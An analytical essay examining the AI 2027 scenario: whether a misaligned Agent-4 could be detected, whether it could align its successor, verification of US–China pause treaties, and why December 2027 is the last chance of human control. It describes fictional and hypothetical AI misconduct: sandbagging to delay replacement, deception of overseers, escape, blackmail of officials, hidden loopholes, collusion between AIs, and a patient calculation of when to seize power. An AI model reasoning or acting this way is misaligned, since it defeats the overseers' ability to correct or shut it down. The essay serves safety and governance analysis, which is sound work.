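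A researcher writing on Anthropic's alignment research blog was more hopeful. He thought that if an early human-level AI was misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The slowdown ending supports his view, since outside researchers find proof of Agent-4's misalignment within weeks. But his claim is about early systems and depends on someone using the right technique. If he is right, OpenBrain's best chance was to investigate Agent-4 thoroughly before letting it design anything.

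Even good tests might have been inconclusive, so the committee would also have needed to be willing to block Agent-5 without proof that it was dangerous. In October, the executives asked for proof that Agent-4 was dangerous. The committee could instead have asked for proof that Agent-5 was safe and kept it switched off until someone provided it.

The illustrative figures from October would have supported this, since they make stopping the better choice once the chance of misalignment reaches 5%. After the quick fixes, a reasonable member might still have put the chance that Agent-4 was misaligned at about 30%. Evidence Agent-5 arranged should not have lowered that estimate, because Agent-5 would have produced reassuring results whether or not it was safe. But refusing Agent-5 would have left a misaligned Agent-4 in place, so the committee would have had to stop using both.

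Real companies may get some outside checking. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that, in September 2026, Anthropic repeated its plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could design tests without relying on the AI being tested, but someone would also need to act on their findings.

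### Whether Agent-4 could align its successor

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 in about a month, which people could not do at all. In an online response, a writer called Gatlen gave Agent-4 a 7.4% chance of aligning Agent-5 well enough in that time and a 21.3% chance of believing it had succeeded. If both guesses are right, Agent-4 would be wrong about two-thirds of the time when it thought so.

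An AI that doubted its successor would have good reason not to build it, since Agent-5 would make Agent-4 obsolete. Gatlen expects Agent-4 to stall for as long as it can, perhaps by deliberately writing worse code, or by raising alarms about Agent-5 and then proposing research to fix the problem. Only outside pressure, such as a more capable AI from DeepCent, would force it to go ahead. Gatlen put the chance of a delay of three months or more at 58.2% if Agent-4 did not trust its work. Combined with his other guess, that makes the overall chance about 46%. He calls these numbers intuitions, and the decimal places overstate their precision.

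Kokotajlo and colleagues include a mild version of this in the story. Agent-4 holds back on research that would lead to its replacement, which gives it more time to align Agent-5. Lifland told AXRP that Agent-4 did not have much room to hold back.

On the podcast, the host, Daniel Filan, asked why alignment should be easy for AIs if it is so hard for people. Lifland agreed that the two difficulties are probably related, but he listed several possible advantages for an AI:

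- Agent-4 already has its goals, so it might only need to pass them on, while people have to instil goals that no AI yet has.
- If training tends to produce the same goals each time, Agent-4 might get what it wants without doing much.
- An AI that changes itself gradually could check at each step that its goals have not shifted.

Lifland conceded that some of these do not fit the story. Agent-5 has a different goal from Agent-4, so Agent-4 cannot simply repeat its own training. Filan pointed out that an AI that valued power for its own sake would want power for itself, which for Agent-5 could mean taking over from Agent-4. Filan also doubted that the change would be gradual, since companies usually train a new network from scratch. Lifland was most confident in the amount of effort Agent-4 puts in.

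An appendix to the scenario adds that Agent-4 can explore designs that contain actual copies of itself, which would make it easier to build a successor that serves Agent-4. People cannot embed copies of themselves nearly as efficiently.

Gatlen's one-month objection is weaker than it looks, because a month at 60 times human speed gives each copy five years of thinking. But experiments still take ordinary time, and effort alone would not tell Agent-4 whether Agent-5 was loyal or only pretending. OpenBrain has the same problem with Agent-4. In the story, Agent-4 solves mechanistic interpretability, so it can look inside Agent-5 and check. Any reason to doubt that Agent-4 could do this in a few weeks is also a reason to doubt that Agent-5 would reliably serve it.

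### How a failure would change the date

If Agent-4 failed to make Agent-5 obey it, that would not necessarily help people, because Agent-5 would not follow the Spec either and would still be far more capable than anyone monitoring it.

A delay would help more. If Agent-4 stalled for three months, Agent-5 would arrive in February 2028, and people would have about three more months to gather trustworthy evidence against an AI that had already made mistakes. But DeepCent might catch up during the delay, which would increase the pressure on the committee to race. If nobody used the extra time to investigate, the delay would only postpone the same outcome.

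If instead Agent-4 thought it had succeeded but Agent-5 had goals of its own, Agent-4 might have a reason to report Agent-5 to people. The committee would then have a capable monitor that was no longer on Agent-5's side, but it would have to decide how much to believe an AI that had lied to it for months. The two AIs might also prefer to make a deal, as Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI do in 2028, in which case the date of the point of no return would hardly change.

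The point of no return could also come earlier. Lifland told AXRP that an AI's best reason to escape might be that it cannot align its successor, because it would lose its influence either way. If Agent-4 escaped in October, the last chance of a complete shutdown would have passed before Agent-5 existed. But if people noticed the escape, they would have much clearer evidence than the safety team's memo, and the committee would be more likely to act against the copies it still controlled.

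### How much of this work AI did in 2026

By 2026 a weaker AI had helped align a stronger one, though on a much easier task than Agent-4's. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to correct ten common faults in other models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents searched the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Depending on the fault, they closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one.

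In August Anthropic described another test, in which it asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In 60 hours Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5's best method used only about 2,000 training examples.

The comparison with people is weaker evidence. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and improve their proposals, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human one. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 work on training a strong model with only a weaker one to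 supervise it. Anthropic concluded that automating this kind of research was "already practical".

None of this shows that an AI could align a successor that hid its goals. The benchmarks cover faults that researchers already know how to measure, and a model that behaved well only during tests would score well on them. Anthropic also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. In *AI 2027*, that kind of training undoes Agent-3's good behaviour.

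In the experiment, Anthropic forbade Claude from training its own character directly into the other model, and a monitoring AI read each proposed method before it ran. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them, or 2.4%. Anthropic thinks this caught most of the cheating because the agents still tended to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models might not. In the scenario, OpenBrain gives up the safeguard of readable reasoning in March 2027.

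AI was also doing a growing share of AI research in general. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of this work Claude does, on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (fully autonomous). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude collaborated or led on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. In June, Anthropic had written "We are not there yet" about AIs that design their own successors, in *When AI builds itself*.

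OpenBrain is well past that point by November 2027, but Anthropic already had a similar shortage of human attention in August 2026, when about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, a tenth of the number of Agent-4 copies. Business Today reported in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* that these agents spent around 80% of their sessions waiting for people to respond. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50 of them.

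In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, and the share was 12% for research that AI carried out. The Business Times reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company considers these figures conservative because, when work helped safety and capability equally, it counted that work as capability.

Anthropic compiled the index from its own records, so outsiders have to take much of it on trust. METR's researchers, who saw more from inside the company, also found that its staff use Claude mainly as an assistant. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that the researchers saw signs that autonomous work could soon matter more. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's CSET, says the public evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on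 patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed that companies also track whether safety research and human oversight are keeping pace, which capability tests cannot show.

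## The pause treaty China offers and what a verified slowdown needs

A treaty could have stopped both OpenBrain and DeepCent, which would have removed the executives' main argument for keeping Agent-4. In the race ending, China seeks a treaty with the Americans in August 2027, a month before Agent-4 appears, and again in November, when OpenBrain deploys Agent-5.

### Two approaches, three months apart

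In August, American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty with China might contain. They discuss whether the two countries could halt research if someone found evidence of an AI going rogue, and how each could monitor the other. Large data centres are hard to hide, and nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But officials would rather extend America's lead, and the Chinese overtures "lead nowhere". Two months later, OpenBrain's safety team has the kind of evidence the diplomats had considered, but the two countries have no agreement to halt research.

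China asks for a pause because it expects to fall further behind. New American restrictions on chip exports will probably widen the gap, and by August China has lost its last spy inside OpenBrain. Its hawks want to move against Taiwan instead, which would be much more dangerous.

By November the General Secretary understands that the United States could soon use AI to bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have shown him a frightening case that AI systems are misaligned. He offers "unprecedented concessions", which AI 2027 never specifies, in exchange for a pause. Most Americans favour negotiating. OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while America is winning, and the President agrees.

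Their confidence comes partly from Agent-5's recent demonstrations. Nothing in the story suggests that Agent-5 argued against the treaty, and the demonstrations may have made that unnecessary.

### What America would have given up

A pause that froze both countries would have left America three months ahead, with seven times China's computing power. But America would have given up the chance to turn that lead into a decisive victory, as well as the weapons and products expected from Agent-5.

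The larger risk was cheating. DeepCent was only three months behind, so a short period of secret research could have erased the lead. The offer's value therefore depended on whether America could detect a violation in time.

Under the illustrative figures for the October vote, stopping is justified once the chance of misalignment reaches 5%. A treaty that cut the chance of losing the lead from 50% to 20% would have lowered that threshold to 2%.

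### Where the chips are

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what such a treaty might look like. In it, America and China slow AI development so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Its six authors include Kokotajlo and Larsen, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Like *Plan A*, MIRI's stricter draft agreement begins with the chips, but it would halt progress towards superintelligence.

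*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by advisers to the UN, explains that computing power suits verification because inspectors can measure it and only a few companies have enough of it to build leading AIs.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, summarised its method for tracking AI chips in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so the two governments would order them to supply only licensed buyers. Most existing chips are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Investigators would trace the rest through sales records. Plan A estimates that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips.

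Most of China's chips would be fairly easy to find in November 2027. One site next to a nuclear power plant holds 60% of them and draws four gigawatts, and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. The remaining quarter would be harder to find, particularly since China has smuggled in some of its chips, which makes sales records unreliable.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways to keep track of chips after the first count. Inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, the chips could report their own location, but that requires special hardware.

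### What the chips are doing

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip's location whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new AI. *Article VII* of the draft treaty MIRI favours lists several ways to check. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, heat and network traffic. They could also require the operator to declare every job, then rerun some jobs on their own machines and compare the results.

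Repeating a small sample of jobs can be enough to catch false declarations. Suppose inspectors repeat a random 1% of declared jobs, and a repeat always exposes a false declaration. They would catch an operator who falsified 100 jobs about 63% of the time, and one who falsified 300 about 95% of the time. Sampling cannot catch jobs that the operator never declares, so inspectors would also need to compare the declared work with the power and traffic they measure.

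Rivals would also have to agree on equipment that neither side could rig. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap the network cables between chips, so that neither country has to trust the other's chips. A system like this might enforce rules such as a ban on leading AIs that reason in neuralese. To comply, OpenBrain would have had to reverse its March 2027 decision to adopt neuralese.

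### Limits on research as well as training

A cap on training runs would have done too little in November 2027. Agent-4 makes most of its progress by thinking and running experiments, so it could have kept improving its methods without training a large new model. Those improvements would have been ready to use as soon as the cap ended.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls this build-up a software overhang. It could cause a burst of progress when training resumes, and a rival might steal the unused methods in the meantime. He therefore wants to restrict the computing power that goes into AI research as a whole.

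Chips can build up in the same way. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo warned that if a deal collapsed after some years, the race might resume with 10 or even 100 times more computing power. A pause that ended badly could then leave people with less time than no pause would have.

Plan A limits how capable AIs may become, and both countries raise that limit together. It also requires companies to publish their AI research. A company that secretly wanted to pull ahead would have to share its discoveries with every competitor, and outsiders could see when it was taking risks.

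### What happens when someone cheats

Plan A designs the deal on the assumption that each side will cheat as much as it can. It calculates that if China hid 1.5% of its chips, China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, the point at which AIs rapidly improve themselves.

That margin would have been much less reassuring in November 2027. If China had run a model as efficient as Agent-4 on 1.5% of its chips, the way OpenBrain does, it would have had about 2,250 copies working at 60 times human speed. This is an upper bound, because DeepCent's model was weaker and the copies would have had few chips for experiments. But a hidden stock of chips matters far more once AIs can do the research.

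To discourage countries from leaving the deal, the plan provides for destroying data centres built after the deal began, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. If either country broke the agreement, both would return to roughly where they started.

In November 2027 America could have answered Chinese cheating by resuming research with seven times as many chips as China. China had no equivalent response to American cheating. It could have threatened Taiwan's chip factories, but that would have worked slowly, because America already had its chips and its best AI. China's offer therefore required more trust from China than from America.

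### How Plan A would start, and how it might fail

In Plan A, several alarming episodes in the late 2020s convince the American government that it cannot control AI while the race continues. The President proposes joint regulation and China accepts, partly because it prefers an enforced tie to losing. Plan A assumes that America makes only good decisions, while other countries act in their own interests.

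Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to the interview, the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and the technology would then add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. In the mid-2030s the two countries pause AI development once AIs are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.

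The plan's authors put the chance that something like it happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of catastrophe, which he compares to Russian roulette. Alexander's main worry is that the deal would fall apart. The New START nuclear treaty between America and Russia ended in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Better chips and algorithms would also reduce the hardware needed to train dangerous AIs, until a few scattered computers might be enough.

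### Slowing American companies first

In August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options that America could adopt without China:

- A temporary pause on making leading AIs more capable.
- Minimum shares of computing power for customers (perhaps 70%) and for published safety research (perhaps 25%).
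- A rule that companies may use only AIs that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
- A maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

The nine-month rule would have had the clearest effect on OpenBrain. In October 2027 the company could have used nothing newer than the January version of Agent-2 for research, so Agent-4 could not have designed Agent-5.

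The risk limit is the authors' ideal, but it is the hardest to run well. Their example is a 1% chance of an AI takeover per company per month. Over 18 months, three companies at that limit would run a combined risk of 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%. That is enormous, though lower than the 75% they assume, for illustration, at full speed. Companies would press the assessors to lower their estimates, and a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked.

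A pause would need almost no preparation, and the group would start aggressive limits around the time AI fully automates coding. The group warns that companies could still stockpile training data during a pause. Unless China takes part, these measures would gain little time, since the group estimated that China would catch up in about a year if America stopped.

In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) narrowed the second option to a single cap on the share of computing power a company uses to make AIs more capable. Companies would log every job on their chips and publish how much computing power went to this work, and independent auditors would check the figures. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power this way. Larsen and Dean estimated that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They call this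 "most likely insufficient", so they want governments to spend the year preparing Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

The audit is another weak point. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. Extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing power, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

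Some later work is more optimistic about the US slowing down alone. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argued that a ninefold advantage in computing power lets America slow down without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

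This argument is weaker in the scenario. DeepCent depends mostly on its own research by November 2027, because it has no spies in OpenBrain and only Agent-3-mini is publicly available. A unilateral American pause would have slowed DeepCent less than it would slow Chinese companies in 2026.

### MIRI's stricter agreement

MIRI's agreement would come into force before anyone built dangerous AI. A coalition led by America and China would cap the computation used to train any AI, track chips and check their use. It would also outlaw research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Safe existing AIs would stay available.

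The drafters think this would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. They acknowledge that new methods could weaken it and that governments lack the political will. Inspectors and cameras could start work quickly, while monitoring devices for the chips would take longer.

| Design | Trigger | Main mechanism | Preparation | Weak point its authors name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Alarming episodes in the late 2020s | Inspected data centres and a shared ceiling on capability | One to two years | The deal could collapse |
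| American pacing, August 2026 | AI that automates coding | A pause, then limits on computing power, AI use or risk | Almost none for a pause | Buys about a year without China |
| Compute cap, November 2026 | None; starts in January 2027 | Audited accounts and a 15% cap | Company logs and auditors | Probably too short a delay |
| MIRI's agreement | None; governments adopt it early | Caps on training and a ban on dangerous research | Inspectors first, devices later | New methods and a lack of political will |

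### Objections to Plan A

A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement criticized Plan A, arguing that researchers would probably discover an algorithm so efficient that a superhuman AI could run on modest hardware. He wanted to restrict what researchers may publish, whereas Plan A requires them to publish almost everything.

Another reader replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic research. Someone else pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew a secret algorithm, each could run it without the other finding out. One of the plan's authors was open to restricting publication if the political will existed, but thought doing so would make the public worse at judging the risks.

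The critic is right that chip controls depend on AI continuing to need many chips. No one knows how long that will last, and Plan A does not resolve the uncertainty.

A member of the Lightcone team that worked on Plan A's website disagreed with its approach to chips. He would restrict their supply instead of building many more data centres, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years. Restricting supply would also reduce the danger Kokotajlo described, that the race resumes with far more computing power. But it would give up much of the economic growth that Plan A promises, and that growth may be what persuades governments to sign.

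The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls the plan half a deal because it details how governments would see each other's chips but lacks procedures for deciding what to do next. Kokotajlo suggests a partial answer in his interview. He expects hundreds of officials on each side to talk constantly, as American and Soviet officials did during the Second World War, rather than sign a treaty and go home. That might work while both governments are frightened, but it gives them no way to settle a serious disagreement about when to raise the ceiling.

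Some technologists fear that chip controls would require a surveillance state. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that factories, buyers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as food producers do. Supporters of faster AI progress also dismissed the plan's premise that superintelligence is likely to be deadly. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his team were "not exactly de-growthers", and in Plan A the economy grows by about 85% a year in the early 2030s.

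### Whether two months would have been enough

China makes its second offer less than two months before the end of 2027, the scenario's probable deadline for human control. If the monitoring technology takes one to two years, work on it would have had to start between late 2025 and late 2026. Even an agreement in August 2027 would have left only about four months. By the time China first asked, it was therefore too late for a treaty that allowed AI development to continue under reliable limits.

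A cruder treaty, under which each country shut down most of its AI chips for a time, might have been possible. The AI Futures Project thinks this might be necessary if countries haven't prepared. A shutdown is much easier to check than a limit on research, because a data centre that is switched off uses very little electricity, and inspectors can measure this without understanding any software. China's largest site held most of the country's chips, so even a small team could have covered much of its computing power.

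This would have been very disruptive, because AI was already doing many people's jobs. It would also have had to last while engineers built better monitoring. If the agreement had a 5% chance of collapsing each month, it would have had a 54% chance of surviving one year and a 29% chance of surviving two.

Agent-5 could have designed monitoring equipment faster than any human team, but it might have built in loopholes, much as the AIs later use the 2029 treaty for their own purposes. Human engineers would therefore have had to do the work with weaker AIs or without AI.

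*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, and IFP, an American think tank, recommended using them to prepare verification measures. Such preparation would have made China's offer easier to accept by weakening the objection that China would cheat. But the President turned the offer down because he thought America was winning, and better inspections would not have changed that.

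## December 2027, the last month the authors give for human control

By December 2027 the President has refused China's treaty, and OpenBrain has given Agent-5 more freedom to act. Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup straight away but decides against it, because people could still likely "pull the plug". Kokotajlo and colleagues nevertheless end their account of the month by calling it "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their own future. In the scenario, people therefore probably lose their last real chance to stop Agent-5 at a time when they could still switch it off.

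### How people can have the switch and almost no chance

The "pull the plug" remark is about whether a shutdown would work if people ordered one, while the remark about the last month also covers whether anyone would see the danger and order it.

The numbers in this example are invented, like those for the October vote. Suppose that in December a shutdown would have a 60% chance of working. If there is a 20% chance that the people in charge recognise the danger, and a 30% chance that they then decide to act, the chance that they stop Agent-5 is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 3.6%. Everyone would notice a coup, and the government might then order a shutdown 90% of the time, which would raise the chance to 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%.

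The switch therefore protects people mainly from an AI that attacks openly. Agent-5 almost always follows the rules and breaks them only when it is extremely sure nobody will find out, perhaps to blackmail a stubborn official. Otherwise it adjusts its advice and arranges favours, for instance by telling one politician what a senator wants and suggesting the two work together.

A few people warn that Agent-5 is gathering power. Their best evidence is that its advice seems to play down arguments for acting against its interests. Others dismiss them, partly because earlier warnings about AI-made biological weapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes did not come true.

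Investigators would have struggled to strengthen that evidence within a month. Suppose an unbiased adviser would recommend the option that gave Agent-5 more power in 50% of decisions, and Agent-5 did so in 60%. Investigators would need about 100 comparable decisions before the gap reached two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. Senior officials rarely make that many similar decisions, and Agent-5 could give honest advice on any question that looked like a test.

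### Why Agent-5 waits

In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that Agent-5 cares much more about reliability than speed. It plans to colonise space and would lose only a tiny share of the resources there by starting a few years late, but it could lose nearly everything in a failed coup. People still have more physical power than Agent-5, including nuclear weapons, and might stop it permanently or set it back for a long time.

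Lifland gave a similar answer on AXRP when Filan asked why a superintelligent AI would take two years to seize power. He said the AI loses little by waiting. Some galaxies move out of reach every year, but he thought too few to matter. The biggest risk might be that people decide to take back control, but he thinks the AI would know this is extremely unlikely. He also mentioned the risk of freak natural disasters, such as a solar flare or an asteroid.

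In the example above, a coup in December succeeds 46% of the time. If Agent-5 instead waits until mid-2030, with a 1% chance each month that people turn against it and shut it down, it survives all 30 months 74% of the time. Waiting is better unless the delay itself reduces what Agent-5 hopes to gain by more than about 38%.

It therefore makes sense for Agent-5 to be patient even if Lifland underestimates the risk that people will take back control. The size of that risk matters much more for people. At 1% a month, they have a 26% chance of regaining control after December, which is far too high for December to be their last plausible chance. At 0.1% a month, they have only a 3% chance. The scenario's date is convincing only if the risk is close to the lower figure.

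Lifland admitted that the reasoning might look a bit odd, since the AI is confident that people will not change their minds but not confident enough that it could manage without them. He said that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. The two beliefs are compatible, because an AI can have every official's trust and still need human workers to repair its power lines.

### What officials would have had to give up

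By December the most powerful members of Congress, Cabinet-level officials and military leaders can talk to Agent-5 directly. It appears on video calls as a charming avatar and works like the best employee they have ever had, at 100 times human speed. Almost everyone with access uses it for hours every day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that within a few months, the prospect of losing it will feel like having to work without a laptop and losing a best friend at once.

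Some officials refuse to use Agent-5. Others call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use it outperform them. An official who gave it up alone would lose influence without weakening Agent-5, so officials would have to give it up together. The President could order this, but the Cabinet members advising him use Agent-5 themselves.

Lifland told AXRP that in reality, too, people who see others becoming far more productive with AI will feel they have to use it. But he thought the government would probably adopt it later than the company did. If officials took until the summer of 2028 to depend on Agent-5, people would have more time than they do in the scenario.

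Losing Agent-5 might also have been less damaging than it seemed. OpenBrain could have restarted Agent-3, as it does in the slowdown ending, and rival companies had their own AIs. Filan suggested that if three companies were tied, each might be trusted by a third of the government. An official who had to give up one AI adviser could then have switched to another. Lifland was unsure, but he thought the government would probably end up trusting one company's AI much more than the others.

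### How much depends on persuasion

Kokotajlo and colleagues deliberately avoid basing the December date on an AI that could talk anyone into anything, though such an AI would make the date easy to defend. They are not sure that even a superintelligence could persuade a typical person to betray their country by typing messages to them. In the scenario, Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying, only faster and better than any person, and they think the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

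Agent-5 has advantages that do not depend on unusual charm. Its advice is better than anyone else's. Many important people already believe it is trustworthy, so it only has to reinforce that belief. Officials also have other worries, including jobs, voters and China.

Experiments have found that conversations with chatbots can change people's opinions, but they provide little evidence about officials. Officials decide policy over weeks, with staff, opponents and journalists arguing against them, and may lose their jobs if they get it wrong, whereas a member of the public can change an opinion alone and in minutes. The scenario also relies more on people no longer checking an adviser that has been right for months than on a single persuasive conversation, and the experiments don't show whether people would stop checking.

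Kokotajlo and colleagues also mention the AI box experiment, a game associated with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. One person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into letting it out. The other player can win by refusing, yet some have lost. Players in the AI's role have also lost some games. The game is weak evidence because nothing serious happens if the AI gets out, but it shows that people can be wrong about how firmly they would refuse.

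### What a shutdown would have required

In August 2027, while officials were planning for a war over AI, a much smaller group considered what to do if an AI went rogue, which they thought was unlikely. The intelligence agencies mainly feared that an AI would escape and ally with a foreign enemy. The scenario compares this to Hernán Cortés, who escaped the Aztec capital, allied with rival cities and came back to destroy it. OpenBrain and the government agreed to have an emergency shutdown system for any data centre where they detected something suspicious.

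That system would have been a poor fit for December. Agent-5 has not escaped, so there is no intruder to detect, and people would have to find something suspicious using monitors that Agent-5 largely designed. The officials also planned for trouble at particular data centres, but by December Agent-5 works throughout the company. The system would have been useful only if a person could trigger it without waiting for an alarm, through switches that Agent-5 could not reach over the network.

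OpenBrain would have needed to build those switches before it put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity in September. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommended in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that governments and developers adopt secure-by-design principles, building protection into a system from the start. In the scenario, OpenBrain had a few weeks at most between agreeing to the shutdown system and putting Agent-4 in charge.

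OpenBrain's data centres are spread across the country, and fibre-optic cables connect them so well that they work almost as one. People would have had to shut them all down at about the same time. If there were ten sites, each with an independent 95% chance of shutting down on schedule, all ten would do so only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If one site stayed on and held a tenth of Agent-5's 400,000 copies, 40,000 would still be running, and they would know that people had tried to turn them off. People could try again, but without the advantage of surprise.

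Cutting the power from outside would not be enough, because data centres usually have backup generators that someone inside each site would have to turn off. OpenBrain's staff could still do this in December, as long as nobody warned Agent-5 first.

Agent-5 reads OpenBrain's messages and emails, so people planning against it would have to meet in person, write on paper and keep away from anyone who discusses everything with their AI adviser. If Agent-5 found out, each copy, thinking at 100 times human speed, would gain almost two years of thinking time for every further week they spent planning. Secrecy is still possible in December, because Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Agent-5 will know everything of consequence in OpenBrain and the government "within a few months", which implies that it does not know everything yet.

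Small clusters of Agent-5 copies handle secret information on extra-secure government machines. OpenBrain has specially trained these copies to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has built in subtle loopholes that let them pass on anything that would help the other copies. Shutting down only OpenBrain's data centres would leave these clusters running inside the agencies that would have to respond to the crisis.

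The President would therefore have had to give orders to the agencies as well as the company. The government would also have had to suspend the software and smaller AIs that Agent-5 had designed for officials, the military, journalists and businesses. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not say that these products contain loopholes, but a careful investigator who had found loopholes in the secure clusters would have to assume that the products might have them too.

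**DeepCent.** If America shut down Agent-5, it would have to rely on much weaker AIs while its Chinese rival was only three months behind. DeepCent's AI is slightly superhuman in early 2028, so China could have taken the lead within weeks. The President would have had three main ways to respond:

- He could have gone back to China's November offer and asked for both countries to shut down their most advanced AIs.
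- He could have taken over the computing power of OpenBrain's American rivals, as he does in the slowdown ending, and used it to build a safer AI.
- He could have attacked Chinese data centres. The Pentagon began planning such strikes in August as a last resort, but they could have started a war.

China's offer was the best of these, because the General Secretary was already afraid of misaligned AI and a joint shutdown would also have removed the danger from DeepCent. America could not have counted on the offer for long. In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI secretly agree to support each other against humans, and each side's AIs urge their own government to rearm. A treaty after that would have needed approval from two governments whose AI advisers wanted to avoid a real shutdown.

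Each of these requirements could be met on its own, but it was hard to meet them all at once, in secret, before officials had seen any harm.

### If the AI had already spread

An AI is much harder to shut down once it has copied itself widely. Vox pointed out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in several data centres. A rogue AI could copy itself to every server it had access to, so stopping it might mean shutting down large parts of the internet.

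In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways the United States might fight an AI that had spread around the world. He chose options that the country could in theory carry out quickly and alone.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which sends out electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. Vermeer estimated that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Many computers might survive because buildings would shield them. The pulses could also cripple the power and communications people needed to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for a first strike.

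America could also try to shut down the internet, but the internet has no central switch and is designed to route around damage. Vermeer thought the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, might be the easiest target. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its main servers have their headquarters in America. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet.

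The remaining option is to use other AIs, either to take up the computing power that the rogue AI needs or to find and delete its copies. Vermeer thought this was more likely to work but highly speculative. An AI free enough to beat the rogue one might itself be hard to control.

Vermeer concluded that none of these tools was likely to be reliable, so prevention was essential and governments should plan together before a crisis. He called the study preliminary. His pessimism applies to an AI that has already spread and can survive without people to maintain it. In December, Agent-5 still depends on human workers, and most of its copies are in places that people can find. Vermeer left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, because they could not reach an AI spread around the world. But he thought they would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse when the locations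 of the targets are known.

People would also need to know which AI to blame. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was responsible, because that would shape the international response. In AI 2027, officials would probably ask Agent-5 to investigate. If it blamed China, they might depend on it even more.

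### Why December rather than November or mid-2028

In November, China has just offered a treaty, and Agent-5 works mainly inside OpenBrain. The Oversight Committee already trusts it, but most senior officials do not yet talk to it every day, so a worried President would still have advisers who did not depend on it. By the end of December, many of those advisers use it for hours a day.

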